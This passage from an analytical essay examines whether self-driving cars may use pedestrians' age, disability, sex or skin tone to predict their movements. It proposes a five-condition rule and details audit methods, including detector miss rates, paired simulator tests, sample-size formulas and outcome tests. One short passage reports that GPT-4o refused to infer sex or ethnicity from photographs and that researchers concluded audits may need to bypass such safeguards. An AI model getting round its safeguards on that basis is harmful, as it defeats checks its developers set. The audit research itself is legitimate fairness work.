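| German ethics code and Road Traffic Act, section 1e | The choice between victims in an unavoidable accident | Yes |
| German traffic code, section 3(2a) | Actions | Required |
| British draft, principle 6 | Outcomes | Yes, unless it raises another group's risk disproportionately |
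| British draft, principle 7 | Actions | Encouraged |
| UN Regulation 185 | Overall safety and how the manufacturer proves it | Probably, if the safety case supports it |
| IEEE 2846 | Inputs, namely assumptions about movement | Yes, if the developer assumes more sudden movement from children |
| EU rule for self-parking cars | Actions | Little need, since everyone gets a small child's margin |

### A rule with five conditions

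A regulator could combine parts of these approaches into a rule about when a car may use a group cue to predict what someone will do. The rule below is a construction, and no country has adopted it. It compares a car that uses the cue with the same car without it, and admits the cue only if five conditions hold:

1. The cue measurably reduces harm, counting injuries to everyone on the road as well as the costs of braking and delay: harm without the cue − harm with the cue > margin of error.
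2. Behaviour and context cannot do the same work: harm with the best available use of behaviour and context alone − harm with the cue > margin of error.
3. The cue only ever widens the safety margin, for every person in every scene: margin with the cue ≥ margin without it.
4. No group ends up at higher risk, including passengers and people in other vehicles: group's risk with the cue ≤ group's risk without it.
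5. Groups wait for similar lengths of time: difference between any two groups' average delay ≤ a set limit.

A cue that meets the second condition will normally meet the first too, but the first is easier to check and can rule out useless cues early. The fourth condition is necessary even if the third holds, because a car that brakes to give one person more room can endanger the driver behind. For the fifth, suppose the limit is half a second. In the first Portland experiment, Black men waited 2.4 seconds longer than White men.

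Here is how three cues would probably fare:

| Condition | Apparent child | Wheelchair | "Men cross more boldly" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Reduces harm | Yes | Yes for easing off, no for a full stop | Not shown |
| 2. Behaviour and context can't replace it | True on an ordinary street, doubtful outside a school | True until the software can read a wheelchair's movements | Probably false |
| 3. Only widens the margin | Yes, if adults keep theirs | Yes, if the car never assumes a typical path | Only if the car slows for men and keeps women's margin |
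| 4. No group at higher risk | Yes, if the car slows gently | Yes, if the car slows gently | Perhaps |
| 5. Similar delays | Probably | Probably | Doubtful |

In the invented kerb example, ignoring age led to an expected loss of 3.8 units for each child who turned toward the road, so the age cue easily meets the first condition. Outside a school, the car should already have slowed for everyone, so knowing a child's age would add little.

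The third condition matters most on the street where 1 pedestrian in 5 is a child, because under it the car may not use the age cue there as a reason to stop braking for adults. If the car drives past an adult instead of stopping at one crossing in ten, and the adult waits three seconds longer each time, the average difference in delay is 0.3 seconds, which is under the limit.

The case of wheelchair users is less clear-cut. Suppose again that the car predicts people's movements from their legs and that wheelchair users step or roll into the road 1 time in 1,000. If a collision again counts as 100 units of harm, responding early to a wheelchair user prevents at most 0.1 units on average. A full stop, which counts as 1 unit of harm, therefore fails the first condition. Slowing slightly, if it counts as 0.02 units, passes as long as it prevents more than a fifth of the collisions.

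A better remedy is software that can interpret the movements of wheels and hands. It must recognise the wheelchair, but only to interpret an individual's behaviour, not to predict it from what wheelchair users generally do. The rule should always allow this. Once such software works well, under the second condition, the car may no longer use the wheelchair as a prior. The third condition protects people like Treviranus's friend, because the car may not pass closely behind a wheelchair on the assumption that the chair will roll forwards.

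The claim about men has some support, since men in Austin broke the crossing rules about 1.5 times as often as women. But most rule-breakers crossed when no vehicle was involved, so this doesn't show that men are more likely to step in front of a car. Even if they were 1.5 times as likely to, knowing a pedestrian's sex would change the car's decision only when the other evidence fell within a 1.5-fold range, compared with a tenfold range for knowing that the pedestrian is a child. Sex labels also did not reliably improve trajectory predictions. The car would probably learn more from a few moments of watching how someone walks and which gaps in traffic they don't take.

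How the car uses the claim also matters. If it drives faster past women because they are supposedly cautious, it fails the third condition outright. If it stops more readily for men, women may wait longer because they are expected to be patient, and a difference of more than half a second would fail the fifth condition.

The second condition would also exclude skin tone as a stand-in for a shortage of marked crossings.

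### How the rule could go wrong

Extra caution can cause rear-end collisions. At 25 mph, a driver who follows one second behind and takes 1.5 seconds to react will hit the car in front if it brakes as hard as the follower can. If it slows at 2 metres per second squared, the follower has plenty of room to stop. Sudden braking can also hurt passengers. For vehicles that carry standing or unrestrained passengers, the European Commission's 2022 regulation normally limits horizontal acceleration, including braking, to 2.4 metres per second squared. These injuries count under the first and fourth conditions, so a manufacturer could not justify sudden stops by considering only the pedestrian's safety. But neither condition fully covers how other drivers respond over time. One respondent to the British call for evidence worried that people might drive more aggressively around cars that seem too cautious.

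Extra care can also single people out. A wheelchair user may resent it if every automated car hangs back, even if each does so for her safety. Recording the cue could also compromise her privacy, because the EU regulation requires cars to log the date, time and GPS position of events such as emergency manoeuvres. A log that also contained the label "wheelchair user" could reveal where a disabled person had been. Cars could delete such labels after each encounter, but investigators would then find it harder to check how the car had used them. Using the smallest cue-based adjustment that meets the first condition would at least make the difference in treatment less visible.

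A manufacturer could evade the third condition by raising the speed that the car uses without the cue. Suppose that a car passes everyone at 20 mph. The manufacturer raises this baseline to 25 mph and uses a cue to slow to 20 mph for women. On paper, the cue only widens margins. In practice, women are no safer than before, and the car's stopping distance for men has grown from about 10.2 to 14.5 metres, on the braking figures used above. The rule therefore needs a further inequality:

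baseline speed ≤ speed a careful and competent driver would choose for a pedestrian of unknown group

The British draft and the UN regulation already use a careful and competent driver as their standard, so regulators would not need a new one, but they would have to define this speed for typical scenes. They should also compare each software update with the last approved version, group by group. Otherwise a manufacturer could raise the baseline a little at a time.

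The legal scholar Hin-Yan Liu has warned that autonomous vehicles could introduce a larger problem, *structural discrimination*. Human drivers differ, so a pedestrian whom one driver treats badly may get better treatment from the next. A fleet running the same software repeats the same choice everywhere, so even delays within the limit add up. Someone who waits 0.4 seconds longer than others at 20 crossings a day loses about 49 minutes a year, always for the same reason. A regulator who took Liu's warning seriously would limit the total burden on each person, counting the effects of all manufacturers' cars together.

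Liu has also discussed "immunity devices", which people could carry to make cars avoid them. A beacon for blind pedestrians might be a good use, because the person chooses to give the cue. But if anyone could buy one, safety would depend partly on money. The third condition would stop cars from giving people without a beacon less room than before, but the fifth would be hard to meet if cars always stopped for people with one.

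The five conditions don't cover some structural effects. Participants in the York workshop considered a car that avoids driving or picking up passengers in a neighbourhood with a lot of vandalism and a large ethnic-minority population. The car uses a context cue, classifies nobody and leaves every pedestrian's safety margin unchanged, but residents may find it harder to get a ride. The participants thought courts would have to decide whether such a policy was justified.

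## Testing whether a system uses group cues, and with what effect

To enforce the five-condition rule, or almost any other rule about group cues, a regulator has to find out what a car does. An audit has to establish whether the car detects people in every group equally well, whether a group cue changes how it acts, and whether that change reduces harm. A good result on one of these doesn't guarantee a good result on the others. A car programmed to slow down for children could still endanger them if its cameras often miss them. Another car might detect every wheelchair user but brake later for them than for anyone else.

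### Whether detectors miss some groups more often

A *pedestrian detector* is software that finds people in a camera image and draws a box around each one. Auditors compare its boxes with hand-drawn ones and calculate the *miss rate*, the share of people the detector failed to find.

Brandão (2019), in *Age and gender bias in pedestrian detection algorithms*, tested 33 detectors on photographs of 589 people in streets and other urban places. Only 7% of the people, about 41, were children. All of the 24 most accurate detectors missed children more often than adults, on average about 1.4 times as often. The difference between the sexes was smaller and could have been due to chance. Brandão did all the labelling alone, and the photographs were not taken from cars. The most accurate detector missed children almost twice as often as adults, but it found more of the children than the second most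 accurate detector did. An auditor who looked only at the gap between groups might therefore have recommended a detector that missed more children.

In *Dark-Skin Individuals Are at More Risk on the Street*, Li, Sarro and colleagues (2023) ran a larger audit, testing eight detectors on 8,311 images from cameras on cars. In the first posted version, the average miss rate was 19.67 percentage points higher for children than for adults, and 7.52 points higher for people with dark skin than for people with light skin. In the latest version, from 2024, the gaps are 20.14 points for age and 0.44 points for skin tone.

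The original skin-tone gap came almost entirely from two detectors, YOLOX and RetinaNet. Both missed exactly 38.78% of dark-skinned pedestrians, and the identical figures may point to an error in the analysis. The other six detectors had an average gap of about 0.2 points. In the latest version's results for dry weather, YOLOX and RetinaNet miss less than 4% of dark-skinned pedestrians and detect them slightly better than light-skinned ones. The 2023 title no longer fits the results, but the gap for children remains, and it appeared in all four datasets Li and colleagues used.

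Both audits are out of date, because the newest detector in either is from about 2021. More recent tests give little support for a general skin-tone gap. *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M* (2025) reports that a newer detector, YOLO11, found roughly 82% to 83% of people whatever their perceived group, and that the small differences between groups ran in opposite directions on two datasets. Pathiraja, Liu and Senanayake (2024), in *Fairness in Autonomous Driving*, got contradictory results from a single dataset. Their detector did better on light-skinned people across all the photographs, but it did better on dark-skinned people by most measures when they kept only photographs in which everyone had the same skin tone.

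Pathiraja and colleagues also tested the detector in a driving simulator, where it did worse on child-sized figures. Its confidence was no lower for these figures when they were close to the car, which suggests the problem is mainly that a small, distant body fills few pixels. Li and colleagues explained their own results the same way.

*Beyond Overall Accuracy* (Khoshkdahan, Akbari and colleagues, 2025), the largest recent test, compared pedestrians by posture rather than by age, sex or skin tone. It ran eight detectors on 194,909 pedestrians from 31 European cities. The detectors did worse on people who had their legs together, kept their arms straight or stood side-on to the camera. The side-on result is worrying because someone crossing in front of a car is usually side-on. The detector with the lowest overall miss rate also had the smallest gaps between postures, so accuracy and equal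 treatment did not conflict in this test.

None of these tests covers the complete system in a commercial self-driving car, which records each pedestrian in many frames and often uses laser scanners too. In Li and colleagues' latest version, the detectors missed about 44% of children and 24% of adults in single images. If misses were independent between frames, the detectors would miss only 1.6% of children and 0.08% of adults in five frames in a row, but the miss rate for children would be more than 20 times the rate for adults, up from less than twice. In practice, neighbouring frames share the same shadows and parked cars, so both five-frame rates would be higher.

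### Who appears in the driving datasets

Auditors can measure a group's miss rate only if the images contain enough labelled members of that group. For *Attribute Annotation and Bias Evaluation in Visual Datasets for Autonomous Driving* (2023), Fernández Llorca, Frau and colleagues had five annotators label more than 90,000 people in six widely used datasets. The labels covered age, sex, skin tone, means of transport and whether the person was in a group. About 1% of the people were children. Wheelchair users made up less than 0.1% of every dataset and did not appear in two of them.

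Those percentages imply only about 60 wheelchair users among 90,000 people. If a detector missed 12 of the 60, the estimated miss rate would be 20%, with a margin of error of about 10 points either way. Wheelchair users could be 50% more likely than other pedestrians to go undetected without an auditor being able to tell. Filming where disabled people often cross, or paying some of them to take part in tests, would enlarge the sample faster than labelling more of the same footage.

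*LTV-YOLO* (2026), which presents a heat-sensing detector for young pedestrians, notes that traditional datasets still lack age labels and often represent children poorly.

The labelled people are also unusually easy to see. Li and colleagues labelled only pedestrians who were at least 50 pixels tall and almost fully visible, and Fernández Llorca and colleagues excluded small figures because annotators could not judge their sex or skin tone. These are sensible ways to get reliable labels, but they leave out many of the people a car is most likely to miss, including any child who is mostly behind a parked car.

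### Changing only the pedestrian's appearance

An auditor can test whether a group cue changes what a car does by running a pair of scenes in a simulator. In the first, a simulated pedestrian walks to the kerb, turns and steps out. The second keeps the same path, pose and timing but uses a different figure. A simulator can test everything from the camera to the brakes, whereas FairYield changed only the words in a description. In *Realistic adversarial scenario generation via human-like pedestrian model* (2026), for example, Autoware, a complete open-source driving system, drives through CARLA, a widely used simulator.

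The available pedestrian figures limit what a simulated test can show. Pathiraja and colleagues had to choose from CARLA's catalogue of 50 pedestrians, which they could not easily customise. They had only one figure for each skin tone, and nearly all the figures were clothed so that only the face and hands showed. They found little effect of skin tone, but a comparison of two figures is weak evidence about other pedestrians. They also noticed slight differences between runs that should have been identical. An auditor should therefore run some scenes twice with the same figure, to measure how often the car's decision varies between identical runs.

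Changing "only" the cue has a fairly clear meaning for skin tone, but a much less clear one for a wheelchair, which changes a person's height, outline and way of moving. An auditor could make a wheelchair follow a walker's exact path, but real wheelchairs don't step sideways, and the person's pose would still have to change. A child's height raises a similar problem, because a parked car hides a child for longer than an adult on the same path.

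Whether to remove such differences depends on what the auditor wants to know. The auditor should make both figures visible from the same moment, for instance by removing the parked car, to test whether the software responds differently to children, but should leave the car there to test whether children are as safe as adults. Suppose a car stops for 91% of adults and 80% of children with the parked car there, and for 91% and 90% without it. Then visibility accounts for 10 of the 11 percentage points between adults and children, and driving more slowly past parked cars would help more than changing how the software responds to children.

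If one part of the software passes labels such as "child" to another, the auditor can also edit the label without changing the image, which isolates the label's effect. But this would not reveal a planner that responds to height or skin tone directly from the pixels, so the auditor still needs the test that uses different figures.

### How many scenes a test needs

Suppose a car yields to 91% of one group and 89% of another. To have an 80% chance of detecting this difference, at the usual 5% significance level, an auditor who tests each group in separate scenes needs:

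scenes per group = 7.85 × (*p*₁ × (1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂ × (1 − *p*₂)) ÷ (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

Here *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the two yielding rates, and 7.85 comes from the chosen power and significance level. The formula gives about 3,500 scenes per group, or 7,000 in all. Most of them are needed to average out differences between scenes, since a car may stop in nearly every easy scene and in few of the hard ones.

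A paired test removes those differences by using every scene twice. Scenes in which the car does the same thing for both figures say nothing about which group it favours, so the number of pairs depends on how often the decision changes:

pairs = 7.85 × share of pairs in which the decision changes ÷ (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

Pairing reduces the number of runs only if the car behaves consistently. If swapping the figure changes the decision in 3% of scenes, against one group in 2.5% and against the other in 0.5%, the auditor needs about 590 pairs, or 1,180 runs instead of 7,000. If the two decisions in a pair were as unrelated as decisions in different scenes, they would differ in about 18% of pairs, and the auditor would need about 3,500 pairs, or 7,000 runs.

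These figures are for one comparison. An auditor who tests ten cues that have no effect, each at the 5% level, has about a 40% chance of at least one false alarm. The auditor should therefore decide in advance which comparisons matter most, and retest any surprising result on new scenes.

### Whether the cue reduces harm

A paired test could show that a car slows more for children without showing that this makes anyone safer. To find that out, an auditor can compare the car with a version that lacks the cue. Engineers should retrain the software without the cue rather than just blank it out, because software that has learned to rely on a cue may behave strangely when it is missing. The auditor then runs both versions through the same scenes. Only the scenes in which they act differently can show whether the cue helps or harms safety.

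The simulated pedestrians in this comparison have to react to the car, since a real person may hurry, stop or step back when a car hesitates. *Generating Realistic Safety-Critical Scenarios for Vehicle-Pedestrian Interactions* (2026) found that CARLA's standard pedestrians do not respond to a car's speed, acceleration or closeness. This suits a paired test, which needs identical paths, but makes these pedestrians a poor guide to injuries. Wang and colleagues' simulated pedestrian would be better because it reproduces ten crossing behaviours documented in people. To test protection for children, it would need a child's eye height and probably a child's judgement.

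An auditor should also check calibration within each group. If the car predicts a 1% chance of stepping out for some children and 2% of them do, it underestimates the risk, and a braking threshold that is nominally the same for everyone is in effect twice as high for them. An auditor needs about 1,000 such children to tell 2% from 1% reliably. If 1 pedestrian in 100 is a child, that could mean reviewing footage of 100,000 pedestrians.

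Besides calibration, the auditor has to check how well the estimates separate the people who step out from those who don't. The car that could detect only leg movements, for example, was well calibrated for wheelchair users but still endangered them.

Braking complicates both checks. When a car slows, a pedestrian who meant to wait may cross, and one who was about to run out may stop in surprise. The record then doesn't show what would have happened if the car had kept going. A manufacturer can reduce this problem by running the software while a person drives, without letting it control the car, though the person's braking affects pedestrians too.

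The most direct evidence that a group cue improves safety would be fewer collisions, but collisions are too rare for this to be a practical test. Suppose a car without the age cue injures one child every 500 million miles, and the cue halves that rate. To have an 80% chance of detecting the improvement, the manufacturer would have to drive each version about 24 billion miles. About 70 children would be injured during the test, so it would be unethical even if the manufacturer could afford it.

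Auditors therefore count near-misses. One common measure is:

time to collision = distance to the pedestrian ÷ speed at which the gap is closing

A car 12 metres from a pedestrian and closing at 8 metres per second will reach them in 1.5 seconds at that speed. An auditor might count every encounter in which this time falls below 1.5 seconds. Hard braking is also useful to measure, because it may warn of danger to the pedestrian and is a risk in itself. *Realistic adversarial scenario generation via human-like pedestrian model* counts trials in which the car slows at more than 2.5 metres per second squared.

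Comparing near-miss rates can mislead if near-misses turn into collisions more often for one group. Suppose 1 in 1,000 near-misses with walking adults ends in a collision, compared with 1 in 200 with wheelchair users, who can't jump aside. A car with equal near-miss rates for the two groups would then hit wheelchair users five times as often. Equal near-miss rates therefore don't establish equal safety without some evidence of how often near-misses become collisions for each group.

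### Comparing how often searches succeed

For decisions that burden people, such as searches, auditors can use a different method, which Gary Becker proposed and economists now call the *outcome test*. If police search Black drivers on weaker grounds than White drivers, searches of Black drivers should find drugs or weapons less often. The auditor needs only the results of the searches, not everything the officer saw.

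In 2001 John Knowles, Nicola Persico and Petra Todd applied this idea to about 1,600 searches on a highway in Maryland. Police found contraband on 34% of the Black drivers they searched and 32% of the White drivers. The economists took these similar rates as evidence against prejudice towards Black drivers. The rate for Hispanic drivers was 11%, which suggested prejudice towards them.

Comparing success rates can mislead because prejudice affects how suspicious a driver must be before officers will search, whereas the success rate is an average over everyone they search. Suppose officers search anyone with at least a 10% chance of carrying contraband. If the suspicious White drivers all have a 30% chance and the suspicious Black drivers a 15% chance, searches of White drivers succeed twice as often. The comparison would indicate bias against Black drivers, although the officers apply the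 same standard to both groups.

The test can also make the opposite mistake. Suppose officers search White drivers only if the search has at least a 20% chance of success, but search Black drivers if it has at least a 10% chance. The suspicious White drivers all have a 20% chance, while half of the suspicious Black drivers have a 10% chance and the other half 30%. Searches then succeed 20% of the time for both groups, so the test would miss the double standard. Statisticians call this the problem of *infra-marginality*.

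Knowles, Persico and Todd address this problem with a model in which drivers know how likely police are to search them and adjust their behavior until everyone police search is equally likely to be carrying contraband. The average searched driver is then as likely to be carrying it as the least suspicious one. This requires drivers to respond very precisely to search rates, which seems unlikely.

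Camelia Simoiu, Sam Corbett-Davies and Sharad Goel proposed a repair in 2017, the *threshold test*. It uses both the share of drivers whom police search and the share of searches that succeed to jointly estimate how risk varies within each group and the threshold of suspicion at which officers search. Applied to 4.5 million traffic stops in North Carolina, the test found lower thresholds for Black and Hispanic drivers than for White drivers. It is a clear improvement on comparing averages, but it depends on assumptions about the shape of the risk distributions, because two observed rates per group are too few to determine both the threshold and the distribution.

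An auditor can't directly observe an officer's threshold for searching someone, but can read a screening program's threshold from its log if the program records its risk estimate for each person along with its decision. The auditor still has to check whether those estimates are calibrated for each group. If the program overestimates one group's risk by a factor of two, it will search members of that group at half the true risk at which it searches others, even though the recorded threshold is the same.

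The outcome test is a poor fit for yielding because a vehicle that stops for a pedestrian changes what the pedestrian does next, whereas a search reveals what was already in the car.

### Finding out who belongs to which group

Many of these checks require the auditor to know people's age, sex, race or disability, which a rule may forbid the car to infer. Checks on real traffic have this problem, but the paired test in a simulator avoids it because the auditor chose the simulated figures.

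One option is to ask people to label the footage. Fernández Llorca and colleagues measured how often at least one of their five annotators disagreed with the others. Depending on the dataset, annotators disagreed about the age of 3% to 8% of people, the sex of 14% to 42% and the skin tone of 12% to 32%. Many of these disagreements arose because one annotator chose "unknown" and another guessed. The low disagreement on age makes the annotators look more reliable than they were, because almost everyone in the images was an adult. Two annotators agreed on age about 95% of the time, but they would have agreed 91% of the time by chance.

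Random mistakes in the labels make a real gap look smaller. If 20% of the people labelled as dark-skinned have light skin, and 5% of those labelled as light-skinned have dark skin, a true gap of 2 points will appear as 1.5. The auditor would then need about 6,300 scenes per group instead of 3,500. Non-random mistakes can create a gap where none exists, for example if annotators tend to label people in dim photographs as dark-skinned and the detector struggles in dim light.

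Group results can also be estimated from census data, without labelling anyone by group. Kumar, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Mind the Gaps*, did this for software that predicts which places people will visit next, using the phone records of 4.9 million people in Texas. They worked out where each person lived and measured the software's accuracy in each area. For each group, they then averaged the area accuracies, weighted by how many members of that group lived in each area. Estimated accuracy was 39.0% for White people and 33.5% for Black people.

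This method assumes that the software is equally accurate for every group within an area, so it can detect only differences between areas. Suppose a car stops for 95% of White pedestrians and 85% of Black pedestrians everywhere. One district is 20% Black and the other 80%, so the car stops for 93% of all pedestrians in the first and 87% in the second. The census method would put the gap at 3.6 points instead of 10. If both districts had the same racial mix, it would find no gap at all. Larger areas usually make the underestimate worse. When Kumar and colleagues used counties instead of postal areas, their estimated gap between White and Black people fell from 5.5 points to 3.2. Applying the method to pedestrians adds a further error, because many cross roads far from home.

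A third approach is to have another model infer the labels, which is practical for millions of images. But that model may fail on the same people as the system under test. Moussi, Ronval and colleagues (2026), in *WIDER-FAIR*, labelled 16,256 images by hand and found that face detectors did notably worse on Black people's faces. If an auditor used such a detector to choose which faces to label, the audit would miss many of the people of most interest. For this reason, *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M* tested YOLO11 for bias before using it to find people automatically.

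A model's safeguards can also interfere with testing. Yoldas and colleagues had to leave GPT-4o out of their image tests because it refused to guess the sex or ethnicity of people in photographs. They conclude that audits may sometimes have to bypass these safeguards.

The most reliable labels come from people who describe themselves. An auditor could recruit volunteers, including people who use different kinds of wheelchair, and have them approach a car on a closed track with a safety driver on board. The sample would be small, but the auditor would know who was in it, and everyone would have consented.

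| Source of labels | Main weakness | Where it works best |
|---|---|---|
| Human annotation | Disagreement over sex and skin tone, and no labels for small or hidden figures | Age and wheelchairs in recorded video |
| Census estimates | Can't detect differences within an area | Finding districts that get worse service |
| Inference by a model | May fail on the same people as the system under test | A first sort of large amounts of video, which people then check |
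| Volunteers' own descriptions | Few people, who may not be typical | Track tests, especially with disabled people |

A ban on inferring race or sex should therefore cover the car's driving software but not the auditor. An independent body can hold the race and sex labels, provided it never passes them to that software.

### Who could run the tests

Outsiders can do some of this testing without permission. Researchers could repeat the Portland experiment with robotaxis in place of human drivers, or film robotaxis at junctions as Haddad and colleagues filmed drivers in Austin. If a fleet stopped for 91% of one group and 81% of another, about 185 crossings per group would probably be enough to detect the difference. The researchers would need many different pedestrians, since the six actors in Portland were too few. Most such teams could not detect a two-point gap, and they could not tell whether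 any gap they found came from the detector, the prediction or the threshold.

Manufacturers have the software, footage and simulators needed for testing, but they also have a reason to prefer reassuring results. It would probably be best for the authority that approves the vehicle to commission an independent laboratory to run the manufacturer's software on scenes the manufacturer has not seen, so that engineers cannot tune the car to the test. The laboratory should repeat the paired tests after every significant update.

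For this to work, the manufacturer would have to keep:

- a runnable copy of every version of the software that has been on the road, with its thresholds;
- the labels and probabilities that the software produced for each pedestrian in the sampled encounters, and what the car then did;
- short sensor recordings of those encounters, so that auditors can add their own labels and check for people the car never detected;
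- the version without the cue, and the results of comparing the two.

The sample must include ordinary encounters as well as emergencies. If a log of emergency manoeuvres records that a fleet braked hard for 40 children and 200 adults in a year, auditors cannot tell whether those numbers are high without knowing how many children and adults the cars passed. Pedestrians who were never detected are even harder to count because the car's log has no entry for them. Auditors would have to look for them in random stretches of video during which the car recorded nothing unusual.
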